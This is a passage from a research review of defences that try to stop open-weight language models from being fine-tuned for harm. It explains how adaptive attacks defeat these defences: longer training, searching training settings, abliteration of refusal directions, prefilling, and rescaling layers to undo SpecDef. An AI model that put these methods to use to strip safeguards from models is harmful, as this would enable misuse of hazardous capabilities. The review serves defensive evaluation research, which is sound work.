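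The attacks were more reliable when run with a widely used Hugging Face training program instead of the developers' own programs. They then consistently left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended one. RepNoise's own program had computed the attacker's loss on the questions and meaningless padding as well as the answers, which may have weakened the original attack. About 75% of the questions in RepNoise's test set also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so the test did not measure how the defence handles new questions.

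Small changes to the attack settings also affected the results. One of the original attacks on TAR gave very uneven results and sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy with about the same amount of computation. Attacks that train only an adapter also largely broke TAR, as the original paper had reported.

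The schedule probably mattered because TAR's protection depended on the first few steps. Under the original settings, the gradients at the start were extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. With a gentler start, the loss fell smoothly towards zero. Tamirisa and colleagues chose their entropy loss partly to avoid a defence that worked only in the opening steps, but the released model still seems to have some of that weakness.

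### Hidden knowledge and side effects

Both defences were meant to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if the information were gone, training on unrelated data could not bring it back. Yet training on 100 examples with no harmful content restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful behaviour. The TAR model's biosecurity score also largely recovered after training on text that its developers had wanted the model to retain.

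These results show that a test limited to harmful data can miss an attack that a filter for harmful content would also miss. They do not mean that any honest customer would undo RepNoise, since earlier researchers had written or selected the 100 examples to weaken safety training.

The first TAR model that the developers released could score higher on the biosecurity questions without any fine-tuning. It scored 24% in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers extract the choice from the full answer. The low score was partly due to how the questions were asked. The developers' second release did not have this problem.

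Both releases had side effects that the original evaluation had missed. The table shows scores before any attack, as percentages.

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
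| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

MMLU fell by only about 10 points, but both releases lost nearly all their ability to solve school mathematics problems, often because they produced nonsense. The second release also gave garbled answers to many harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. Both releases fulfilled more general harmful requests than the undefended model did, even though TAR was supposed to make the model safer.

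The original paper's headline figure hid another weakness by averaging the results of all 28 attacks. Twenty of them were versions of the same approach on the same biology data. Only two trained an adapter, which was the most effective kind of attack, so they had little influence on the average.

Results for two defences from 2024, each tested on one small model, cannot show how misleading fixed tests are in general. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that TAR made some attacks less reliable, which may still raise an attacker's costs. The results are worrying because the attacker needed to know so little. Only the new schedule came from studying how TAR works, and an attacker might use a different data order or a standard training program without knowing about the defence. Since Qi and colleagues tried only a few variations, even their highest scores are lower bounds on what an attacker could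 achieve.

### An attack that works one time in five

An unreliable attack is still useful to someone who can repeat it. If an attack works one time in five and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. The chance is 0.89 with ten attempts and above 0.95 with 14.

Suppose also that a successful attempt raises a hazardous knowledge score to 60%, while a failed one leaves it at 25%. A paper that reports the mean over many runs would give 32%. But an attacker who makes five attempts and keeps the best model can expect about 49%. A researcher who runs the attack only once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail.

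Five attempts take about five times the resources of one, and the attack budget must cover them all. With open weights, the attacker can test each copy in private and discard the failures. In a fine-tuning service, every attempt is another job that the provider charges for and can inspect. The attempts are also not independent if the provider closes the account after catching one.

Random variation can make a defence look better or worse than it is. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* tests a combination of Vaccine and Booster twice with identical settings. After the attack, the model refused two of ten harmful prompts in one run and four of ten in the other. With Booster alone, it refused five of ten, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%. The paper reports that the difference between the combination and Booster alone is not statistically significant.

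More test prompts would reduce the uncertainty about each trained model but would not remove the differences between training runs, which an attacker can exploit by trying again.

### The longer record of adaptive evaluation

Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle usually traced to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Machine learning researchers relearned it while working on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. Developers repeatedly published defences that did well in their own tests, and other researchers then broke them with variations on simple, known attacks.

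Two papers from that period became standard references. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner circumvented defences that made a model's gradients less useful to the attacker without making the model robust. TAR's early jump in loss looks similar, since it disrupted the attacker's first steps but a gentler start got past it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, helped establish the expectation that researchers design attacks for the particular defence they are testing.

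The same problem recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They reached an ASR above 90% against most of the defences, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. These attackers could change only the model's input text, whereas an attacker with open weights can also change the model.

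## Which open-weight defences hold when the attacker adapts?

No defence tested so far holds against every change an attacker can make. Most defences built into a finished model fail when the attacker trains for longer, searches for better settings or attacks without fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data has withstood far more training, but it only protects against an attacker recovering particular knowledge.

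### Training for longer

The simplest way for an attacker to adapt is to keep training. Zloczower and colleagues tested this by fixing the rest of the attack and following each run through three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples. They used six defences: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and the unlearning method of Fan and colleagues, which they adapted to suppress harmful answers in general. They applied each defence to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B, then attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 checkpoints in each run, and also ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

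All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to harmfulness after three passes. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

The comparison with the undefended model is more informative than the count of 72. Harmfulness that starts near zero can hardly fall, so it would probably rise slightly even under a successful defence. But in most defended runs, it rose during the first pass, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. Many of these defences therefore seem to have done little even to delay the attack.

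Some attacks also damaged the model. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Capability is the average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Capability at release | Final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
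| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The Vaccine run is the worst of these for the provider, because the attacker's final model was both more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP is supposed to make harmful training ruin the model, but this attacker's model lost only about 7 points of accuracy. VAA did more damage on Qwen3, where accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 earlier in that run, so the attacker would do better to keep an earlier checkpoint, if it was still capable enough.

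Defences generally failed, and the only clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model's accuracy at release was 0.425, against 0.664 for undefended Zephyr, so a provider with a reasonable capability floor might never release it. VAA did not keep harmfulness this low on the other three models.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed, so any single result, including this exception, could partly reflect chance. They used one dataset and one loss, and repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones. They tested six of the fifteen defences in their survey, leaving out RepNoise, TAR and SEAM. They also chose the settings for four of the defences partly by using the same questions that measured capability. VAA on Zephyr might still fail under an attack longer than three passes.

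Most of these restrictions made the attacker weaker than a real one. The attacker did not choose new data, change the loss or use any knowledge of the defence, and still succeeded in most runs.

### Searching for better settings

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) let the attacker search for good training settings, trying 40 for most combinations of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This is close to the attacker's problem in the bilevel form, with a capability floor and a limit of 40 attempts.

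Without the floor, the search on Qwen3 8B chose a fully fine-tuned version that scored as very harmful but whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of attack to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques. But its average score of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights, so an attacker who searched the settings could do almost as well without jailbreak techniques.

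Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct released by the defences' developers. The undefended model reached 0.88 under its worst attack. TAR lowered this by 0.12, but the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

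CRL, an extension of Circuit Breakers, reached a harmfulness of 0.87 under its worst attack. It did better after fine-tuning on harmless data, where average harmfulness was 0.26 instead of 0.35. It may therefore reduce accidental damage, even though it barely hinders a deliberate attacker.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and average harmfulness there still reached at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

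Many of these defences may have been designed for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. They tuned Booster and a variant of TAR specifically against it. Booster lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. The TAR variant lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

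When the same tuned models faced the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case. This meets Rosati and colleagues' definition of weak resistance, since the defences work only while the attacker's budget is small. Hossain and colleagues did not tune the defences against the strong attack, so other settings may resist it better.

Developers of the most capable open-weight models rarely publish results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, with reported results.

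### Attacking without fine-tuning

An attacker who has the weights does not have to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two methods that need less compute than fine-tuning and no gradients. Abliteration edits the weights to remove a refusal direction, much like the attacks that Muhamed and colleagues studied. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

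These attacks avoid the mechanism that many defences depend on. With SEAM, for example, an attacker who takes no training steps never triggers the loss of general ability and can still use the harmful knowledge from pretraining.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after abliteration, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
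|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the attacks raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across models and test sets. In their own results, though, the TAR model already fulfilled 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack. The summary also mostly describes abliteration. Prefilling alone left SEAM's rate at 10% or less on the 8B model, although it raised the rate from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model.

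The figures after abliteration overstate how easily an attacker could get harmful answers, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each 8B model and counted a request as fulfilled if any version gave a harmful answer. A real attacker would have to sort through the answers to find the ones that fulfil the request.

Kuo and colleagues also tested smaller searches, choosing the edits by their success on a separate set of requests. With one edited version of the SEAM model, the ASR was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. With five versions, it rose to 69%, 95% and 90%, so an attacker can defeat SEAM with five versions instead of 96. TAR held up better, with five versions reaching 14%, 47% and 56% respectively.

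However, TAR's advantage is hard to measure because Kuo and colleagues report two different results for the full search on HarmBench, 33% and 77%. The TAR model was also much less capable before the attack, scoring 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM. Applying one edit to all requests changed each of these scores by no more than 1.5 points, so the attacker kept nearly all the capability that remained after the defence.

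*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found similar weaknesses in three other models: Qwen3.5 9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive defence, and SafeLM 1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. Two families of attacks substantially increased the rate of harmful answers. One combined malicious system prompts with prefilling, and the other removed refusal from the model's internal representations. The paper recommends testing models against changes to prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

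### Training against the cheaper attacks

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which puts a different attack, abliteration, into the provider's inner problem. During training, the provider simulates abliteration on the current model, picks the edit that makes harmful answers most likely, and trains the model to make those answers less likely after the edit. The provider can add ART to an existing defence.

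On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART alone reduced the ASR after abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the ASR from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced it from 76% to 55%. ART alone also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, shows why the provider has to prepare for both kinds of attack. A different model judged these answers, so the rates are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

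| Defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART does not simulate fine-tuning in training, and it had no effect on that attack. Adding TAR helped, but an attacker who could choose between fine-tuning and the kind of edit ART does simulate would still succeed 67% of the time. Kuo and colleagues tested ART against that same kind of edit. Results from Muhamed and colleagues, whose attacker re-estimated the refusal direction after each removal, suggest that a more persistent attacker might do better.

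*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that lets the attacker remove refusal but causes serious mistakes in the resulting answers. The model behaves almost normally until someone attacks its safeguards. Across eight attacked models, judges found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. An evaluation that checked only whether the model complied would miss this protection.

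The attacker can respond by asking repeatedly and comparing the answers. Comparing 64 answers per request recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on Qwen3 14B, and for considerably more on some other models. The tests focus on attackers who have no reliable information of their own. An attacker who could check the answers independently could more easily discard the false ones.

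### Filtering the pretraining data

The defences discussed so far all try to control what a model does with knowledge it already has. A provider can also remove that knowledge from the pretraining data. The attacker then has to teach the model the subject, instead of only changing how it responds to requests.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training documents to remove biology that could serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords goes to a small language model, which decides whether to remove it. Most documents contain fewer than two and skip this second check, so the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

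O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the full set. In their strictest version, they skipped the second check and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew much less about the target subject but did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

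O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the removed subject, over about 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning it after this training, which O'Brien and colleagues say is more than ten times what the best defences applied after pretraining can withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the protection from Circuit Breakers.

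Ten thousand steps does not take much computing in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can train for 100 steps can probably train for thousands. They expect good training data to be harder for attackers to get than computing power.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that the attacker supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the removed subject, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could simply read it, and so may gain little from the model.

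Filtering also seems to do little to prevent behaviour that requires no specialized knowledge, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with any request. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm. They suggest that a developer can remove the small number of documents that teach precise facts, but that a general willingness to comply does not depend on any such set. A provider would therefore still need another defence for most requests in a test set such as AdvBench.

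Teaching the model false information did not strengthen the protection. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberate errors about the subject to the later stage of training, but these often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about it. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

The evidence for filtering is narrow, despite the number of training steps. The models were small, were not trained as chat assistants and were less capable than other open models of their size, and the tests covered only one subject. The main result comes from four fine-tuning runs with the same data and learning rate, not from a search like the one in *TamperBench*. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably recover more. A provider also has to decide on filtering before pretraining, so it cannot protect a model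 that already exists.

### Results by defence

The table summarizes the main tests in which someone changed the attack. Harmfulness is a StrongREJECT score, not an attack success rate (ASR). "Developers" means the people who proposed the defence ran the test.

| Defence | Attacker it assumes | What the tester changed | Outcome | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Small changes to activations | Training length | Harmfulness rose in all 12 runs | Zloczower and colleagues |
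| VAA | Small changes to weights | Training length | Stayed low on one of four models, at lower capability | Zloczower and colleagues |
| CTRAP | One harmful step | Training length | Harmfulness rose in all 12 runs, sometimes with a loss of capability | Zloczower and colleagues |
| Booster | One harmful step | Training settings | Helped against a weak attack, failed against a strong one | Hossain and colleagues |
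| SDD | Direct training on harmful answers | Training settings | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of no defence on two models | Hossain and colleagues |
| RepNoise | Reuse of existing harmful features | Data order and training program | About as harmful as no defence | Qi and colleagues |
| TAR | Short fine-tuning runs | Training settings | Worst case 0.12 lower, with a large loss of capability | Hossain and colleagues |
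| SEAM | Training that follows the harmful gradient | Type of attack | ASR of 73% to 96% after abliteration | Kuo and colleagues |
| DDO | One estimate of the refusal direction | Repeated estimates | ASR of up to 65% | Developers |
| PATCHER | Fine-tuning for 300 steps | Learning rate, optimizer, loss and data | ASR of up to 64.4% | Developers |
| ART | One edit that removes refusal | Adding prefilling | ASR of 67% on a small model | Developers |
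| *Fool's Gold* | Removal of refusal | Repeated sampling | Usable answers to 8.3% of requests on one model, more on others | Developers |
| Data filtering | Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Training length, and supplying the information | Withstood 10,000 steps, but failed when the attacker supplied the information | Developers |

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published an adaptive test of DDO, PATCHER, ART or the defence in *Fool's Gold*. The same seems to be true of two defences from November. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces BECON, which reshapes the harmful loss around the released weights to slow fine-tuning, and *INSEP* (2026) proposes a defence against abliteration. Outside testers found that RepNoise and TAR gave much weaker protection than their developers had reported, so a provider should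 treat the results for the newer methods as provisional.

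## Can a provider make harmful fine-tuning too costly?

A provider that cannot prevent an attack may still be able to make it cost more than it is worth to the attacker. Slowing harmful training raises the cost for an unskilled attacker, but one who understands the defence can avoid most of the increase. An attacker can also switch to another model, so the cheapest substitute limits the cost that any single provider can impose.

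### When an attack is worth its cost

In the audit example, the provider deterred attacks through the risk of getting caught. Nobody inspects an attack on downloaded weights, so there the deterrent has to be the cost of the attack itself. Let V be the value of a capable harmful model to the attacker, T the number of training steps needed to produce it and c the cost of each step. F is the fixed cost of finding data, skills and settings that work. The attack is worthwhile only if

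V > F + cT.

Suppose, for example, that V is $1,000, F is $100 and each step costs $0.50. If attacking the undefended model takes 20 steps, the total cost is $110. A defence that raises this to 200 steps makes the training ten times as long, but the attack still costs only $200. To deter this attacker, the defence must hold for 1,800 steps.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MLAC, a forerunner of TAR, described defence in terms of how much compute an attacker needs. The aim was to make a released model so hard to misuse that an attacker would rather start from scratch. Let C(θ) be the compute needed to reach a given level of harmful performance from the weights θ, and let θ_r be a set of random weights. Starting from the provider's model saves the attacker C(θ_r) − C(θ), and the ideal defence reduces this saving to zero.

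The experiment measured how much data, rather than computing power, an attacker saves by starting from the provider's model instead of random weights. They trained a very small model to recognize people's professions from short biographies while blocking it from learning to identify gender. An attacker who could try 50 combinations of settings did about as well with this model as with random weights. A modern language model gives the attacker a far larger head start, and no later defence has come close to cancelling it.

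### The attacker's budget as a yardstick

The four conditions in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (resistance, stability, generalization and trainability) are less demanding. The attacker has a limited training budget and cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch, so the defence only has to hold until that budget runs out.

The resistance condition is stricter when φ, the highest harmfulness the provider will accept, is lower. A provider could set φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. The paper also describes a looser standard, which requires only that the attacked model be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, but it does not count meeting this standard as a real defence.

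How well a defence generalizes affects the attacker's data costs. If it works only against examples like the provider's own, the attacker can avoid it by collecting a different kind of example. The paper therefore distinguishes between new examples in the same domain, such as other toxic text, and examples in another domain, such as harmful questions and answers.

Trainability is optional in this framework, but if honest users cannot fine-tune a model, they have a reason to find ways around the defence. According to the paper, there would be strong social pressure to do so. Any tool they published would also lower F for attackers.

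Fine-tuning steps are a convenient unit for the attacker's budget, but the number needed for an attack depends on the attacker's settings, so a provider should count steps under the settings that suit the attacker best. Most of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested eroded within 3,375 steps.

### Why sharper curvature slows training

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies one way to increase T. The convergence rate is the speed at which training approaches a low loss. It depends partly on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots the low point and can leave the model with a higher loss than before.

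A loss with two weights, x and y, shows the effect:

loss = (Lx² + y²)/2.

The curvature is L in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. A gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηL and y by 1 − η. If L = 1, training finishes in a single step of size 1, which takes both weights to zero.

If L = 100, a step size above 2/100 makes x grow. With a step size of 1/100, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step. Cutting y by 90% then takes about 230 steps, because 0.99²³⁰ is about 0.1. The best fixed step size for this loss, 2/101, roughly halves the number of steps, but that number still grows in proportion to L.

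An attacker who knows about the stretched coordinate can undo it, because the defence changed only how the problem is written in terms of the weights. Substituting u = 10x turns the loss into (u² + y²)/2, and one step is again enough.

### SpecDef: the same outputs with sharper curvature

Rosati and colleagues' method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), does something similar inside a neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which stretches the input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α and inserts an extra layer that shrinks the result by the same factor.

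SpecDef with α = 1,000 would replace a layer's single weight of 3 with a weight of 3,000 followed by one of 0.001. The product is still 3, so the outputs stay the same. But adding 0.001 to the second weight doubles the output, while adding 0.001 to the original weight would hardly have changed it. An attacker therefore has to take very small steps to avoid wrecking the model.

Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the network's greatest curvature that rises with the largest singular value of a suitable matrix. The standard formulas they use for training time also rise with curvature. But these formulas give how many steps are enough to guarantee success, and training can finish sooner, so the evidence that SpecDef stops real attacks comes mainly from the experiments.

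SpecDef aims to leave no learning rate that works. Many language models stop learning when the rate falls below about one in a million. If the curvature is high enough, any rate above that makes training diverge, so the model breaks down instead of improving. Changing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. Even with α at one billion, an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on four standard benchmarks changed by at most about one point.

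A small α can help the attacker. With one optimizer, setting α to 1,000 shortened the average attack from 316 steps to 140, because the sharper curvature produced larger gradients without causing divergence. SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so it fails the trainability condition. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods might restrict the effect to particular kinds of data.

### Steps needed to recover removed knowledge

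Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier methods by fine-tuning each model on biosecurity questions from WMDP. They counted the steps until accuracy on held-out questions passed 60%, stopping at 510 steps or when the model broke down. The table gives averages over three runs for some of the methods at the lowest and highest of five learning rates.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps, lowest rate | Steps, highest rate |
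|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached | 33 |
| GradDiff | 23% | Not reached | 50 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | Not reached | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | Not tested | 126 |
| ELM with SpecDef (α = 10,000) | 20% | Broke down | Broke down |

ELM, GradDiff and NPO-SAM (developed by Fan and colleagues) are unlearning methods. TAR seems very strong at the lowest learning rate, where its accuracy was still only 31% after 510 steps, but at the highest rate it resisted the attack for only 66 steps. In the invented example, going from 10 steps to 66 would add $28 to the cost of the attack.

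The model with filtered pretraining data, from O'Brien and colleagues, lasted longest among the models the attacker recovered. It is a different model from the others, so the comparison is rough. The attacker also trained on 1,020 questions from the same collection as the test, so some of the gain may come from learning the questions' style.

SpecDef made every run break down by the first check, at step 10. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success because the attacker wants a working model. On a different task, removing refusals from Llama 3.1 8B, every run broke down at α = 1,000,000 but not at α = 10,000. Three optimizers designed to cope with uneven curvature also failed to defeat SpecDef at high values of α.

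### The limit theorem

None of these attackers used what they could have known about SpecDef. An attacker who notices the added layers can multiply each pair of matrices back together, just as 3,000 × 0.001 gives 3. A provider might disguise the pairs, so Rosati and colleagues prove a limit that also applies to disguised versions.

Let M be the largest singular value in a defended network with n protected weight matrices. The attacker can reduce it to the kth root of M without changing the network's outputs by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, which makes the network about k times as large.

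The proof relies on splitting a large stretch into several smaller ones. A stretch of 1,000,000 is the same as two successive stretches of 1,000, or six of 10. If the attacker needs every stretch to be at most 10, a defence with M = 10⁶ requires six layers in place of each original one, and a defence with M = 10¹² requires twelve. The provider can raise M from 10⁶ to 10¹² in seconds, but this only doubles the size of the model the attacker needs.

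A second theorem shows that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the network's other components, such as its activation functions, do not greatly amplify signals or have very large derivatives. Under these conditions, a defence that relies on very high curvature must leave large singular values in the weights, where the attacker can split them.

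The theorem guarantees smaller singular values, and the experiments show that fast training returns. After SpecDef changed one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, an attacker could recover the hazardous knowledge by adding one to three layers, even with α at one billion. The attack took 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 for the same model without SpecDef.

Undoing SpecDef across a whole network took more memory and time. On SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the defended model about four times larger when α was 100,000, six times larger at one million and ten times larger at ten million. Memory use rose from 1.63 GB to as much as 9.30 GB, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are no obstacle for a model this small, but a tenfold increase in the size of a very large model could exclude attackers who have only a few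 processors.

### Which defences the theorem rules out

Rosati and colleagues say the result applies to any method that maximizes the time harmful training takes. They argue that a provider can slow training in only three ways. It could trap the attacker at a bad local minimum of the loss, but such points are rare and hard to find. It could start the model further from the harmful weights, but pretrained models are already close to them. The remaining option is to raise the curvature of the loss.

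Their analysis of older defences supports a narrower reading. RepNoise, TAR and several unlearning methods seem to make the harmful loss unusually flat in some directions, which leaves the attacker little gradient to follow. They do not work by raising curvature, since the singular values of the defended models closely match those of the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues accept that their framework does not rule out such methods as a class.

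An attacker can exploit a different weakness in these methods by applying a mild version of SpecDef, which restores the missing slope. This cut the number of training steps needed from more than 510 to 26 against RepNoise, from more than 510 to 70 against NPO-SAM, and from 100 to 20 on the undefended model. TAR resisted this better, with an average accuracy of 51% when the runs ended, and at least one run broke down.

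The theorem also does not cover defences that stop the attacker from freely changing or running the weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that hardware checks and forms of encryption could provide stronger guarantees. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers releasing most weights openly while the provider locks a small set that is critical to safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses encrypting parameters so that only users with a key can modify the model, but describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

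### Does removing the information guarantee a high cost?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing knowledge from a model does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. Filtering the pretraining data may therefore not be enough, even though it leaves an attacker no knowledge to rescale.

The simplest example has one weight, a. The input X is 1 or −1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model's output is aX. At a = 0, the output is always zero. The harmful loss is (a − 1)²/2, so a single gradient step of size 1 takes a to 1, where every answer is correct. The model's structure made the answer easy to learn even though the model initially contained no information about it.

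They then rescaled the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained, without changing the models' outputs. The attack was short, at 293 updates. The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions used in training and on held-out ones, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to speed up training | 69.3% | 54.0% |
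| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow down training | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on the held-out ones. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude in one passage that the apparent resistance is only an artifact of how the weights represent the model. That conclusion is too strong for three runs of a short attack, especially since a 6-point gap remained on the held-out questions.

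Elsewhere they say that filtering can still be useful and that their result limits only what filtering can guarantee. The experiment shows that a step count from one version of the weights can be a poor measure of the work an attacker must do, because a rescaling that takes little compute may make the next attack much faster. It does not repeat the 10,000-step attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran.

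### Safety without an attacker, security against one

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security regime, in which someone is. SpecDef could be useful in the safety regime, for example by preventing a user from accidentally removing a model's refusals. It would do so by stopping them from training the model at all, unless they first undid the defence.

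In the security regime, SpecDef mainly deters people with little skill or computing power. Rosati and colleagues say that it would not stop a state from developing weapons. SpecDef raises F in the cost inequality for an attacker who has to work out what went wrong, but raises it little for one who already knows.

The skill is also needed only once. If a capable attacker publishes a repaired copy of the model, everyone else can download it without understanding the defence. A provider that relies on making harmful fine-tuning too costly therefore has to deter the most capable person willing to share the result, even if most attackers are unskilled.

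### The cheapest substitute

An attacker may not need this provider's model at all. Henderson and colleagues made this point about restricting access to models, since malicious users can turn to an equally capable model if one is openly available. The argument below extends the point to defences built into the weights. It is deduced from the cost inequality and is not a published result.

Let S be the cost of obtaining a harmful substitute, and let V_S be its value to the attacker. The attacker prefers the substitute when V_S − S is greater than V − (F + cT), which is the same as

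F + cT > S + (V − V_S).

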